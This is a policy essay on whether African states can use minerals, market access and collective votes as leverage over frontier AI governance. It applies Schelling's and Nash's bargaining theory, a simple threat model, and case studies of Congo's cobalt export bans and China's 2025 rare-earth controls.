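# What Bargaining Power African States Have over the Rules for Frontier AI

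## What African states would bargain for, and what makes leverage credible

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms build them, mainly in the United States and China. Laws, technical standards, safety tests and agreements govern how those firms build, test, release and share the models, and people outside Africa write nearly all of these rules. No African state builds frontier AI, but several African politicians and scholars argue that the continent's governments have leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's decision by giving or withholding something it needs. Possible sources of leverage include minerals, access to African markets, data, labour, and the combined weight of the 55 member states of the African Union (AU).

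African governments have already used several of these forms of leverage, usually for ends other than AI rules, such as revenue, privacy or tax. These precedents are easy to misread. An export ban that raises the price of a metal may succeed as a revenue measure without giving a government any say in how a laboratory in California tests its models.

### Who writes the rules at the end of 2026

Developers still make most of the decisions themselves, including which tests to run on a new model, how much risk to accept and whom to let use it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), described it as voluntary and built largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. Developers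 have released some of the strongest models only to selected companies, which feeds worry about concentrated power, according to *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's laboratory DeepMind, proposed in July a standards body that would vet frontier models before they reached American customers, according to Schoemaker's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026). The laboratories would pay for the body, and it would answer to the US government.

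The US government can bind these firms but has mostly chosen not to. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with many bills to consider, though the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas should become law. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author is reworking that bill to widen the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits where AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The president keeps his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the baseline. The White House can sign a minerals deal with African states, but it can't promise them a statute, and the California and New York legislatures have no minerals policy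 to trade.

Washington's control over hardware is firmer. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025, links chips, computing power and critical minerals.

China's government has built a rival forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including South Africa, founded it in Shanghai in July 2026, and the United States stayed away, according to the South African Institute of International Affairs' *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* The European Union has the most developed binding AI law, the AI Act. EU rules often spread abroad because firms want access to the EU market (the "Brussels effect").

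AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop methods for testing them. The American institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' international network.

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members and writes evidence reports. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is designed to end in a summary from the co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. South Africa wants more, and in September it asked the General Assembly to commit to a global framework, according to Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Seeks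 UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*. But the United States supports only voluntary coordination and opposes binding global governance, according to *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion piece in Arab News.

### Africa's present place

Africa has about 18% of the world's people but only about 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45% of that capacity, according to industry and World Economic Forum data in iAfrica's *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*. SAIIA puts Africa's share at about 1%, most of it used to run models rather than train them. It estimates that the United States and China together host roughly 86% of capacity, and that the United States alone has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*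 (2026) describes the same concentration in advanced chips.

Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, according to a 2024 Financial Times figure cited in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026). *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that only 37% of Africans use the internet, against 67% of people worldwide, and that China and the United States together hold about 84% of AI patents. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025. The AU's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, does not bind member states.

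Africa has little computing power that developers would fear losing, and it depends on foreign suppliers for nearly every AI service it uses. But its small shares of computing and patents are a poor guide to its weight in minerals and votes, which is far larger. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, objects on similar grounds to maps of digital power that show only Washington, Beijing and Brussels, because they reduce every other country to a recipient of someone else's rules or equipment. She asks how the AU can exercise influence when participation is formally broad but control over infrastructure and agendas stays concentrated.

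### What a voice could consist of

People who call for an African voice in AI rules often don't specify what that voice would be. *Voice and Access in AI*, a 2024 white paper by Adan, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes a say in how others govern AI from access to the technology itself. These two categories include at least five demands, which differ enormously in how much the party granting them would have to give up.

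A seat is the easiest thing for African states to win. They already have one at the UN Dialogue, and South Africa has one in Shanghai. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, judged its governance commitments minimal and thin on operational detail. So many countries probably endorsed it partly because it asked little of them, since governments sign more readily when signing commits them to little.

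A veto, at the other extreme, would let African governments block a standard or the release of a model. No forum that writes frontier AI rules offers them one, and a US government that rejects binding global rules from the UN would hardly accept an African veto.

Safety tests in African languages are a more modest and more concrete demand. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and then test whether they do, but a model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in Hausa. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues (2026) which found that safety evaluations designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings. iAfrica cites a 2025 study in which major language models supported only 42 of roughly 2,000 African languages, and only four consistently: Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. A developer or a safety institute could meet this demand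 without any new law, though it would need some translators, testers and time.

Access to models can mean anything from an ordinary subscription to a guarantee that a supplier won't cut a country off. Adan and colleagues examine "structured access", under which outsiders use a model on terms its developer controls. Such access is valuable because it gets a government better service as a customer, but it doesn't give the government a say in the rules.

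The last demand is liability, meaning that a developer pays when its model does harm. African claimants would be asking for something Americans don't yet have at the federal level. National Law Review reports that the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers in US federal courts over certain harms, is still a discussion draft.

The demands most likely to succeed are also the ones that would change frontier AI least, and it is far from clear that African governments want the harder ones. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI as a means of development. When they discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and they said little about concentrated power or the risks of increasingly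 capable models. The sample is small, the two researchers coded it by judgment, and officials may make different demands in private. Still, a government that seldom mentions frontier risk will probably not give up much export revenue for a say in how frontier AI is governed.

### Hlophe's proposal and demand-side governance

The most direct call to use African leverage for AI safety came in March 2026 from Mbali Hlophe, an African National Congress member of the provincial legislature in Gauteng, South Africa, who chairs its committee on e-government. She argued in the South African news site Daily Maverick that African governments have more leverage than they realise because the AI industry depends on their minerals, including cobalt from the Democratic Republic of Congo, platinum-group metals from South Africa, lithium from Zimbabwe and graphite from Mozambique. She wanted governments to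 make access to these resources and to African markets conditional on compliance with international AI safety standards, transparency, technology transfer, and investment in African research, education and skills. She also called for the AU and the Southern African Development Community to hold a summit on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), so that the continent would have a common position before others settled the rules.

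This rests on what she calls the emerging concept of demand-side governance, the idea that influence over AI belongs to those who control market access, mineral supply chains and procurement as much as to those who build models. The label fits market access and procurement, but minerals are a matter of supply. A government that refuses to buy deprives the seller of income and itself of the product, whereas one that refuses to sell ore gives up its own income, and the buyer may already have a large stockpile. The two levers need separate tests because they fail in different ways.

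Other writers recommend parts of the same approach to "middle powers", a looser group of states that don't lead in AI but have something to offer. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that they should use leverage when they import American AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests binding and reciprocal procurement in regulated sectors such as health care and telecommunications. Chatham House lists geographic position, market access and energy as bargaining assets for countries that align with a superpower. Brookings and Chatham House mostly expect leverage to secure investment, guaranteed access and room for manoeuvre. Hlophe wants it to secure safety rules as well, which is much more ambitious.

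An older argument for influence doesn't depend on minerals. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argued that countries of the global south could matter to preventing AI catastrophe in four ways. They might host the data centres that train dangerous models, supply the workers whose ratings steer a model's behaviour, or have local developers who adapt powerful open models into riskier ones. They also have a long history of shaping multilateral rules. The first three claims depend on how the technology develops, and the paper puts forward India, Singapore and Brazil, so the argument applies only to African states that have the same assets. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a route to influence that doesn't involve withholding anything. When great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, a trusted third country could certify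 those claims and mediate between them. The role suits technologically capable states, and the paper's cases include South Korea and Singapore, so this argument also applies only to African states with similar capabilities.

Hlophe's proposal has two gaps. First, "international AI safety standards" does not yet refer to a specific text that a mining ministry could write into an export licence. The candidates are a voluntary American accord, a European statute, a handful of US state laws and some UN reports. Second, her conditions combine safety compliance with investment and technology transfer. Investment and technology transfer would bring jobs and votes, but safety compliance would bring neither soon, so a government that won the other two would have a strong reason to drop it.

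Her own government has not taken up the proposal either. She wrote while South Africa was finalising its national AI policy. In April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft policy because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated, according to SAIIA.

### Threats, outside options and chokepoints

Hlophe's statement that the AI supply chain would collapse without African minerals describes dependence, but dependence alone does not give a state leverage. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), started from the fact that carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. A state that stops its mineral exports, for example, loses the royalties. If the other side refuses to give way, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would only lose the state that income. The other side can foresee this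 and ignore the threat.

Schelling's remedy was commitment, which means the threatener changes its own situation beforehand so that backing down would be worse for it than going ahead. A parliament can pass an export law that leaves the minister no discretion, or a president can stake his reputation on a public deadline. Another method is to divide a large threat into small steps, each of which would hurt the threatener little enough to be believable. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from what he called compellence, which aims to make someone act. Compellence is generally harder because the target has to give way in public, and it needs a deadline and an assurance that the pressure will end once it complies. A demand that developers adopt new safety practices is compellence. If nobody can say which standard counts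 as compliance, the assurance is worthless and developers have less reason to try to comply.

What each side can do without a deal is its outside option, and the mathematician John Nash put this at the centre of his theory in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for what two parties get from an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for what they get if talks fail. Under Nash's assumptions they settle on the agreement that maximises

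$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Suppose two parties are dividing $100m. If both would get nothing without a deal, each takes $50m. If the first party could earn $60m on its own and the second would still get nothing, they split only the remaining $40m evenly. The first party then gets $80m and the second $20m, without either having to make a threat.

A lever can thus work by worsening the other side's outside option or by improving one's own. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers improve the buyer's. African governments have also gained a better outside option, at least as users of AI. Chinese laboratories publish many strong models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run, and SAIIA points out that Washington can't switch off a model once it has been downloaded. But SAIIA adds that Chinese firms have begun to hold back their best systems and that a downloaded model still runs on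 foreign chips. This outside option strengthens a government negotiating over price or access. It helps much less in a negotiation over rules, because a country that switches from an American model to a Chinese one only exchanges American rules for Chinese ones.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) why only some dependence turns into power. Many economic networks run through a few hubs. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can monitor what passes through the hub or cut others off from it. Cutting others off is called the chokepoint effect. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) gives the US ban on China's access to chip-design software as an example. The ban had force because a handful of firms supply the best software, US law applies to them, and a rival product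 takes years to build.

A mine can be a hub in this sense, but a large share of world output isn't enough to make it one. If the ore goes abroad for refining, the refiner may be the chokepoint instead. If buyers can substitute another country's supply, another material or existing stocks, they can get around the hub, and the only question is how long that takes.

### A simple model

A few lines of arithmetic show how these ideas interact. The model is a deliberate simplification. A sender, here an African state, stops supplying something to a target. Let

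- $L$ be the target's loss per month once its stocks run out,
- $T$ the number of months it needs to find a replacement,
- $S$ the number of months its stocks last, and
- $K$ the cost to the target of conceding.

The target suffers only in the months after its stocks run out and before the replacement arrives, so its damage is

$$D = L \times \max(0,\; T - S)$$

If stocks last until a replacement is found, the damage is zero. The threat has force if $D > K$, because conceding then does less damage than holding out.

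The sender also loses some amount $R$ each month, so it has lost $R \times S$ before the target feels anything. Let $V$ be what the concession is worth to the sender. When $R \times S > V$, the sender would lose more than the concession is worth before the pressure even begins, so the target has good reason to doubt that it would go that far.

In an invented example with round numbers, $L$ is $500m, $T$ is 12 months, $S$ is 8 months, $K$ is $1bn, $R$ is $200m and $V$ is $1bn. The damage is $500m × 4, or $2bn, which is twice the cost of conceding, so the threat has force. But it is still doubtful, because the sender would lose $200m × 8, or $1.6bn, before the target lost anything, and the concession is worth only $1bn. With these values of $R$ and $V$, the sender can afford to wait no more than five months.

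| Change to the example | Target's damage | Sender's loss before the target feels anything | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2bn | $1.6bn | Has force, but doubtful |
| Stocks last 4 months | $4bn | $0.8bn | Has force and is believable |
| Stocks last 10 months | $1bn | $2bn | No force, and doubtful |
| Replacement takes 9 months | $0.5bn | $1.6bn | No force, and doubtful |
| Sender loses $100m a month | $2bn | $0.8bn | Has force and is believable |
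| Conceding costs the target $3bn | $2bn | $1.6bn | No force, and doubtful |

Each extra month of stocks spares the target a month of damage and costs the sender another month of income. A target that expects a cut-off will therefore stockpile, and a government that announces its threat long in advance gives it time to do so. The sender's leverage also weakens as the dispute goes on. In the original example, a target that has held out for ten months faces only two more months of loss, worth $1bn, which is no more than the cost of conceding. From then on it will wait for the dispute to end, and the sender has already lost $2bn.

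The five kinds of voice come up again in the last row of the table. A modest threat could be enough to get a developer to test in a few more languages, since it might give up very little by doing so, but hardly any threat would be enough to win a veto over releases, because the developer would be giving up so much.

In a real dispute, prices rise before stocks run out because traders anticipate the shortage. Ore left in the ground can be sold later, so part of $R$ is delayed income rather than lost income, and a state that restricts exports without stopping them may earn more if the price rises far enough. Retaliation adds to the state's losses and should be counted in $R$. For market access, $L$ is the revenue a developer loses, and $S$ is close to zero because nobody can stockpile customers. Leverage therefore depends almost entirely on whether that revenue is large enough for the developer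 to notice.

The model's most serious simplification is treating the target as one actor. In a minerals dispute, a battery maker or a refinery may bear the loss $L$, while the cost $K$ of accepting new safety rules falls on an AI developer or the US government. The firm that bears the loss can lobby for a concession but can't make one itself.

### Six questions for every case

The theory and the model lead to six questions, and the same six apply to a metal, a market, a dataset or a vote.

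1. Does the state control the thing? Legal title isn't enough if smugglers move the ore, if a foreign company owns the mine under a contract the state can't break, or if the data has already left the country.
2. Does withholding it hurt those who write the rules? The loss has to reach a developer or a government with power over developers, directly or through someone it listens to.
3. How fast can the other side replace it? This covers stocks, rival suppliers and other materials, which is to say $S$ and $T$.
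4. What would it cost at home? Lost revenue and jobs count, and so does retaliation, whether through aid, tariffs, or access to chips and models.
5. Would other African states hold together? If a neighbour sells what one state withholds, $T$ shrinks. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, think the global south as a whole unlikely to act as one on AI, because its members' capabilities differ so much. SAIIA is a little more hopeful about the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose members regulate AI differently but might still bargain together.
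6. Can the state trade it for a say in AI rules? This is linkage, the exchange of something in one field for a concession in another. It requires a counterpart with authority over both fields, and a government at home that would choose the say in AI rules over money, roads or a lower tariff when the other side offers those instead.

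## Congo's cobalt export suspension and quotas

Cobalt comes first on Hlophe's list of minerals, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has a stronger case for holding a chokepoint than any other African state. Its mines produced about 230,000 of the 310,000 tonnes of cobalt mined worldwide in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Cobalt* (Ewing, 2026). The Congolese government has also restricted exports, which most advocates of mineral leverage only propose. It stopped them for almost eight months in 2025, rationed them for the next thirteen, and stopped them again on 30 November 2026. It did this to raise the price, for reasons unrelated to AI, but the episode shows who loses when Congolese cobalt exports stop, how quickly, and what buyers do instead.

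### From a ban to quotas and back

Congo exports most of its cobalt as hydroxide, a half-processed powder. By mid-February 2025 the price of hydroxide in China had dropped to $5.60 a pound, at or below the cost of production. Congo taxes cobalt exports by value, so public revenue fell as well, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication. On 22 February the state regulator for strategic minerals, ARECOMS, suspended all exports for four months. The International Energy Agency's *Temporary suspension of cobalt export from the Democratic Republic of Congo* records that the suspension applied to industrial mines and to artisanal miners, who dig largely by hand, and that ARECOMS extended it until 15 October. The two largest producers, CMOC of China and Glencore of Switzerland, declared force majeure, a legal step that excuses a seller from contracts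 it can't fulfil.

The mines kept operating because they get their cobalt from copper ore, and copper was selling well. Congo's cobalt output fell by only about 1% in 2025. The consultancy CRU estimates that miners there have stockpiled more than 200,000 tonnes of cobalt since 2024, according to Miningmx's *Congo to claw back unused cobalt quotas*.

Quotas replaced the ban on 16 October. IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025* gives the limits as 18,125 tonnes for the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. Of each year's 96,600 tonnes, 87,000 go to the companies and ARECOMS allocates the other 9,600 as it sees fit. The annual limit is less than half of what Congo produced in 2024.

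ARECOMS based each company's share on its average output over three years, which favoured older mines over CMOC's new one at Kisanfu. It excluded companies that had exported less than 100 tonnes in 2024, refiners that had not run their own mine in the past five years, and mines with exhausted reserves. It made exceptions for the Entreprise Générale du Cobalt, the state company with the sole right to buy artisanal cobalt, and for a firm that reprocesses a slag heap in Lubumbashi. Exporters must pay a 10% royalty in advance and submit samples for testing. They lose their quota if they transfer it to another company.

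The state could stop exports overnight, but it took months to restart them. Mining Weekly's *Congo's cobalt producers still waiting for export approvals, sources say* (2025) reported that companies were still waiting for approvals in late October. The first truck left only in January 2026, according to Benin Web TV's *RDC : les quotas congolais maintiennent le marché du cobalt sous tension*, which attributes the delay to a shortage of staff to test the hydroxide. ARECOMS let companies carry their 2025 quotas forward, then set a 30 June deadline for using the first-half allowance. Exports nearly doubled in June as companies hurried to meet it. Even so, Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024, according to Miningmx's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

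Cobalt hydroxide prices rose more than fourfold and then fell by about half. The figures below are estimates by the research firm Benchmark, reported in SGGP's *Biến động mới trên thị trường coban*, and two from S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025), converted from dollars a tonne.

| Date | Hydroxide price, dollars a pound | State of Congo's exports |
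|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5.70 | Ban begins |
| Three months later | 11.75 | Ban in force |
| 21 September 2025 | 14.60 | ARECOMS announces quotas |
| 9 December 2025 | 24.80 | Quotas in force, nothing shipped yet |
| Late July 2026 | 23.75 | Shipments recovering |
| Mid-November 2026 | 12.50 | A few days before the second ban |

On 23 November 2026 ARECOMS announced a second suspension, citing falling prices, rising stocks and speculation. The suspension blocks even approved cargo that had not left by the deadline, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). ARECOMS will review it after four months, but exports can resume only if the regulator makes a separate decision. Cobalt on the London Metal Exchange rose from $33,080 to $43,855 a tonne within the week, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Cobalt jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban*.

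### What the restrictions earned

Congo's cobalt exports in the first nine months of 2026 were about 58% below those of the same months in 2024. To earn as much revenue from the smaller volume, Congo needed a price at least 2.36 times as high.

At the pre-ban price of $5.70 a pound, 145,000 tonnes would be worth about $1.8bn. The 61,441 tonnes that Congo shipped in 2026 would be worth $3.2bn at the late-July price but only $1.7bn at the mid-November price. The break-even price is about $13.45 a pound, and hydroxide was selling for less than that when ARECOMS announced the second ban. This estimate is crude because companies sold their cargoes at many different prices. The $5.70 price was also close to a nine-year low, so Congo earned more than $1.8bn in those months of 2024, and a fairer baseline would make the quotas look less profitable. S&P's modelling shows a modest gain, with export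 value about 24% higher in 2027 than in 2024, according to Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026).

The treasury gets only a fraction of this money. A 10% royalty on $3.2bn is $320m, though the state also collects other taxes and owns shares in mines. The government also went most of a year with almost no cobalt exports before it could collect the higher royalties.

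The policy could still achieve its aim without any foreign government changing a law or any company signing an agreement. Traders saw that less cobalt would arrive and bid up the price. A demand for AI safety rules would be much harder to satisfy, because somebody with authority over those rules would have to agree to it.

### Who owns the ore and who refines it

Most Congolese cobalt comes from copper mines in Lualaba province, in the south-east. Plants beside the mines process it into cobalt hydroxide, which is 20 to 40% cobalt by weight. Trucks take more than 20 days to carry the hydroxide to Durban in South Africa, and ships take another month to six weeks to reach China, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Refiners there make cobalt sulphate, mostly for car batteries, or cobalt tetroxide, mostly for phones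 and laptops. Some produce pure metal for jet engine alloys.

Foreign companies dominate the first stage, mining. CMOC produced 117,500 tonnes in Congo in 2025, about 40% of the world's mined cobalt. IISD's *Commodity Profile* (2026) divides output by share ownership and attributes 33% of world production to CMOC, 6% to the Chinese battery maker CATL, and 7% to Gécamines, Congo's state mining company.

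The export rules still bound these companies. CMOC opposed the quotas and warned that they would speed up the move to cobalt-free batteries, according to New America's *The DR Congo's Cobalt Power Move*. CMOC received a quota of 31,200 tonnes, although it planned to produce up to 120,000 in 2026. Glencore instead left much of its cobalt dissolved in its processing circuits while it concentrated on copper. The state therefore controls exports of industrial cobalt, whoever owns the mine.

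Congo does not control refining. China refined 79% of the world's cobalt in 2025, while Finland, in second place, refined 7%. Chinese factories also used about 70% of the cobalt that went into battery cathodes, the part of a battery that contains the metal. Nearly everyone who needs Congolese cobalt therefore gets it through a Chinese refiner, which can blend it with material from elsewhere. A Congolese export ban hurts Chinese refiners first, but it puts limited pressure on China's government, which does write AI rules. Cobalt-free batteries already dominate China's own electric-car market, and many of the cobalt batteries made in China end up in products used abroad.

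### How much cobalt AI uses

The world used 276,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, including 113,000 in electric vehicles, 93,000 in portable electronics and 20,000 in heat-resistant superalloys for jet engines and gas turbines. These figures don't support Hlophe's claim that the AI supply chain would collapse without African minerals, or New America's description of cobalt as essential to AI.

Data centres keep batteries to bridge the seconds or minutes between a power cut and the start of the generators. Many are lead-acid batteries, which contain no cobalt, and newer lithium-ion systems often use an iron-based chemistry that also contains none. The Cobalt Institute estimates that all stationary storage, including grid batteries, accounted for 6,200 tonnes of cobalt demand in 2025, or 2% of the world total. Data centres can account for only part of that. The institute expects storage to grow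 quickly but to add little to cobalt demand, since most of the new batteries will be cobalt-free.

Chips need even less cobalt. Manufacturers of advanced processors deposit it in films a few nanometres thick around some of the copper wiring. A film 10 nanometres thick across a whole 300-millimetre wafer, the disc from which chips are cut, weighs about 6 milligrams. If ten million wafers a year each had ten such films, they would contain about 0.6 tonnes of cobalt. Even if the process wasted nine-tenths of the metal, the industry would need only about 6 tonnes a year, less than a truckload. These assumptions are generous, since most films cover only part of a wafer.

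AI also increases demand for cobalt indirectly. Some data centres get their electricity from gas turbines, whose hottest parts can contain cobalt alloys, and phones that run AI features need larger batteries. A long shortage could raise the price of turbines and phones, but it would hardly stop anyone from training a model.

The first ban came close to showing whether the AI industry needs Congolese cobalt. Congo exported only 1,085 tonnes in the second quarter of 2025 and almost nothing more until January 2026. During those months developers released several new frontier models and announced ever larger data centres. Stocks made up for some of the lost supply, so this doesn't prove that the industry could do without Congolese cobalt permanently. But the main source of cobalt disappeared for most of a year without delaying a model, so cobalt isn't vital to the AI industry.

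Tantalum, which comes from coltan ore found in eastern Congo, has a stronger connection with computing than cobalt does. Tantalum capacitors steady the power supply on circuit boards, and chipmakers use a very thin tantalum layer to keep copper from leaking out of the wiring. Congo mines roughly 40% of the world's supply, but its government doesn't control much of the ore. In April 2024, M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, seized the coltan mines at Rubaya, which supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. UN investigators found that M23 taxed the trade and moved ore into Rwanda. A Congolese export ban would raise the price smugglers receive, and much of the ore would still leave the country. Brazil, Nigeria and Australia also produce tantalum, and electronics makers can replace many tantalum capacitors with ceramic or polymer ones. The layer inside the chip is harder to replace, but it uses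 so little metal that a chipmaker could store several years' supply.

### How buyers replaced Congolese cobalt

Battery makers use far more cobalt than AI developers, so their experience is a harder test of whether buyers can find substitutes. In June 2026 the Cobalt Institute calculated in its *Cobalt Market Update Jan May 2026* (2026) that the quotas would leave the market 80,000 tonnes short that year, or 27% of world demand. China's imports of Congolese cobalt hydroxide had already fallen by 87% between May and October 2025. Cobalt prices were nonetheless falling by August 2026.

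Two Benchmark analysts explain in Investing News Network's *Cobalt Market Forecast* (2026) that Chinese refiners had filled the gap by buying a nickel-cobalt intermediate from Indonesia, recovering cobalt from old batteries and factory scrap, and dissolving stocks of finished cobalt metal. They add that many in the market had underestimated how much cobalt China was holding. According to the consultancy Project Blue, China still had 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes of hydroxide at the end of January 2026, eleven months after the ban began, which was enough for up to three months.

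Indonesia benefited most. It produces cobalt as a by-product of nickel, and its output grew by 29% in 2025 to 42,500 tonnes, slightly more than Congo exported that year. But Indonesian plants need sulphur, three-quarters of which comes from the Middle East through the Strait of Hormuz. After conflict with Iran closed the strait, the Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) cut its forecast of Indonesia's main cobalt product from 49,200 to 44,800 tonnes. Benchmark expects Indonesia to produce about 55,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2027, well below what Congo could supply. Recycling meets about a tenth of world demand, and analysts expect that share to nearly double by 2040.

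The lasting threat to Congo comes from batteries that contain no cobalt. Lithium iron phosphate batteries had 80.9% of China's market in February 2026, according to S&P Global, and a Chinese cathode maker told its reporters that there was no demand for cobalt sulphate. These batteries were already gaining ground before the ban because they are cheap. Higher cobalt prices give manufacturers another reason to switch to them, and a carmaker that has redesigned a vehicle around an iron-based battery is unlikely to change back when cobalt prices fall.

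New America argues that Congo, Zambia, Zimbabwe and other producers should coordinate their export policies, because one country's restrictions can win only short-term concessions. Coordination may be useful for lithium or copper, but it would change little for cobalt, since Congo already produces nearly all of Africa's supply and its main rival is in Asia.

### The threat in numbers

Real figures can replace the invented ones in the model of threats. Before the first ban, Congo exported about 16,000 tonnes of cobalt a month, worth about $200m at $5.70 a pound. The second ban stops a basic quota of 7,250 tonnes a month, also worth about $200m at $12.50 a pound. So $R$, what the sender gives up each month, is roughly $200m in both cases. The companies bear most of this loss, and the true loss is smaller because they can sell their stockpiles later.

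Chinese refiners lasted eleven months and still had up to three months of cobalt hydroxide, so their stocks, supplemented by other supplies, would have lasted up to 14 months ($S$). Congo would have given up about $2.8bn in exports before refiners ran out. A concession on AI rules would have to be worth more than that to the Congolese government, which seems unlikely.

However, high prices hurt buyers long before stocks run out, so it's fairer to count the price rise itself as their loss, $L$. Hydroxide cost about $18 a pound more in late July 2026 than before the first ban. The table shows what that increase would cost each group of users if they paid all of it and kept buying as much cobalt as in 2025.

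| Use | Cobalt used in 2025 | Extra cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 276,000 tonnes | $915m |
| Electric vehicles | 113,000 tonnes | $375m |
| Portable electronics | 93,000 tonnes | $308m |
| Superalloys | 20,000 tonnes | $66m |
| All stationary storage | 6,200 tonnes | $21m |
| Advanced chips, on the generous assumptions above | 6 tonnes | $0.02m |

The restrictions could move the price of cobalt because car and phone makers lose a lot of money from them. Even if AI developers owned every stationary battery in the world, together they would lose only $21m a month, or about $500m over two years. A complete ban over the same period would cost Congo $4.8bn in exports, nearly ten times as much. AI developers would also avoid most of their loss, because data centres can already buy iron-based batteries, which makes the replacement time $T$ close to zero.

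Half a billion dollars is still more than developers would need to spend on safety tests in a few African languages, so the threat could be large enough to make them accept a demand that cheap. But the model shows that nobody would believe the threat, because Congo would have to give up far more than the demand was worth.

The US government is the other possible target, since it could bind the developers. But the United States consumed only about $320m of cobalt in 2025, half of it in superalloys, mainly for aircraft engines. The Pentagon is right to worry about this supply, because few refineries make cobalt pure enough for jet engines. But three of the four main suppliers listed by the Cobalt Institute are in Norway, Japan and Canada, and they rely mainly on nickel ores from outside Congo. Nor were American officials worried enough to complete a purchase for the national defence stockpile.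 They invited bids to supply 7,480 tonnes in 2025, then cancelled the tender. Washington does want better access to Congolese mines, and signed a minerals partnership for that purpose in December 2025, but this does not mean it would give Congo a say in AI rules.

To use cobalt as leverage over AI rules, Congo would also have to assure developers that it would lift the restrictions if they met its demands. That assurance would be hard to believe, because the government restricts exports to keep prices high, and lifting the limits would lower its income. A developer that adopted every safety standard Congo asked for could still expect to face the same quotas the next time prices fell. S&P Global (2025) predicted at the outset that Congo would keep adjusting the quotas to protect the value of its exports, and the ban of November 2026 fits that prediction.

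### China's rare earths

China's rare-earth controls worked very differently. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into strong permanent magnets for motors, hard drives and weapons. China mines about 70% of them, close to Congo's share of cobalt mining. In 2025 it withheld some of them from foreign buyers and won concessions from the United States within three months.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. The ministry issued licences slowly, and by May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Some magnet buyers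 ran short in less than two months, whereas cobalt buyers could draw on stocks for about a year.

The US government first retaliated with measures that included requiring licences for sales of chip-design software to China. In early July it dropped that requirement as part of an agreement to restart magnet shipments. Later that month it said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip sales were part of the bargain over magnets, although other officials said the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If Lutnick was right, China exchanged a mineral for a change in American AI policy, which is the kind of linkage Hlophe has in mind. Even so, the change only concerned access to a chip and gave China no say in how American developers test their models.

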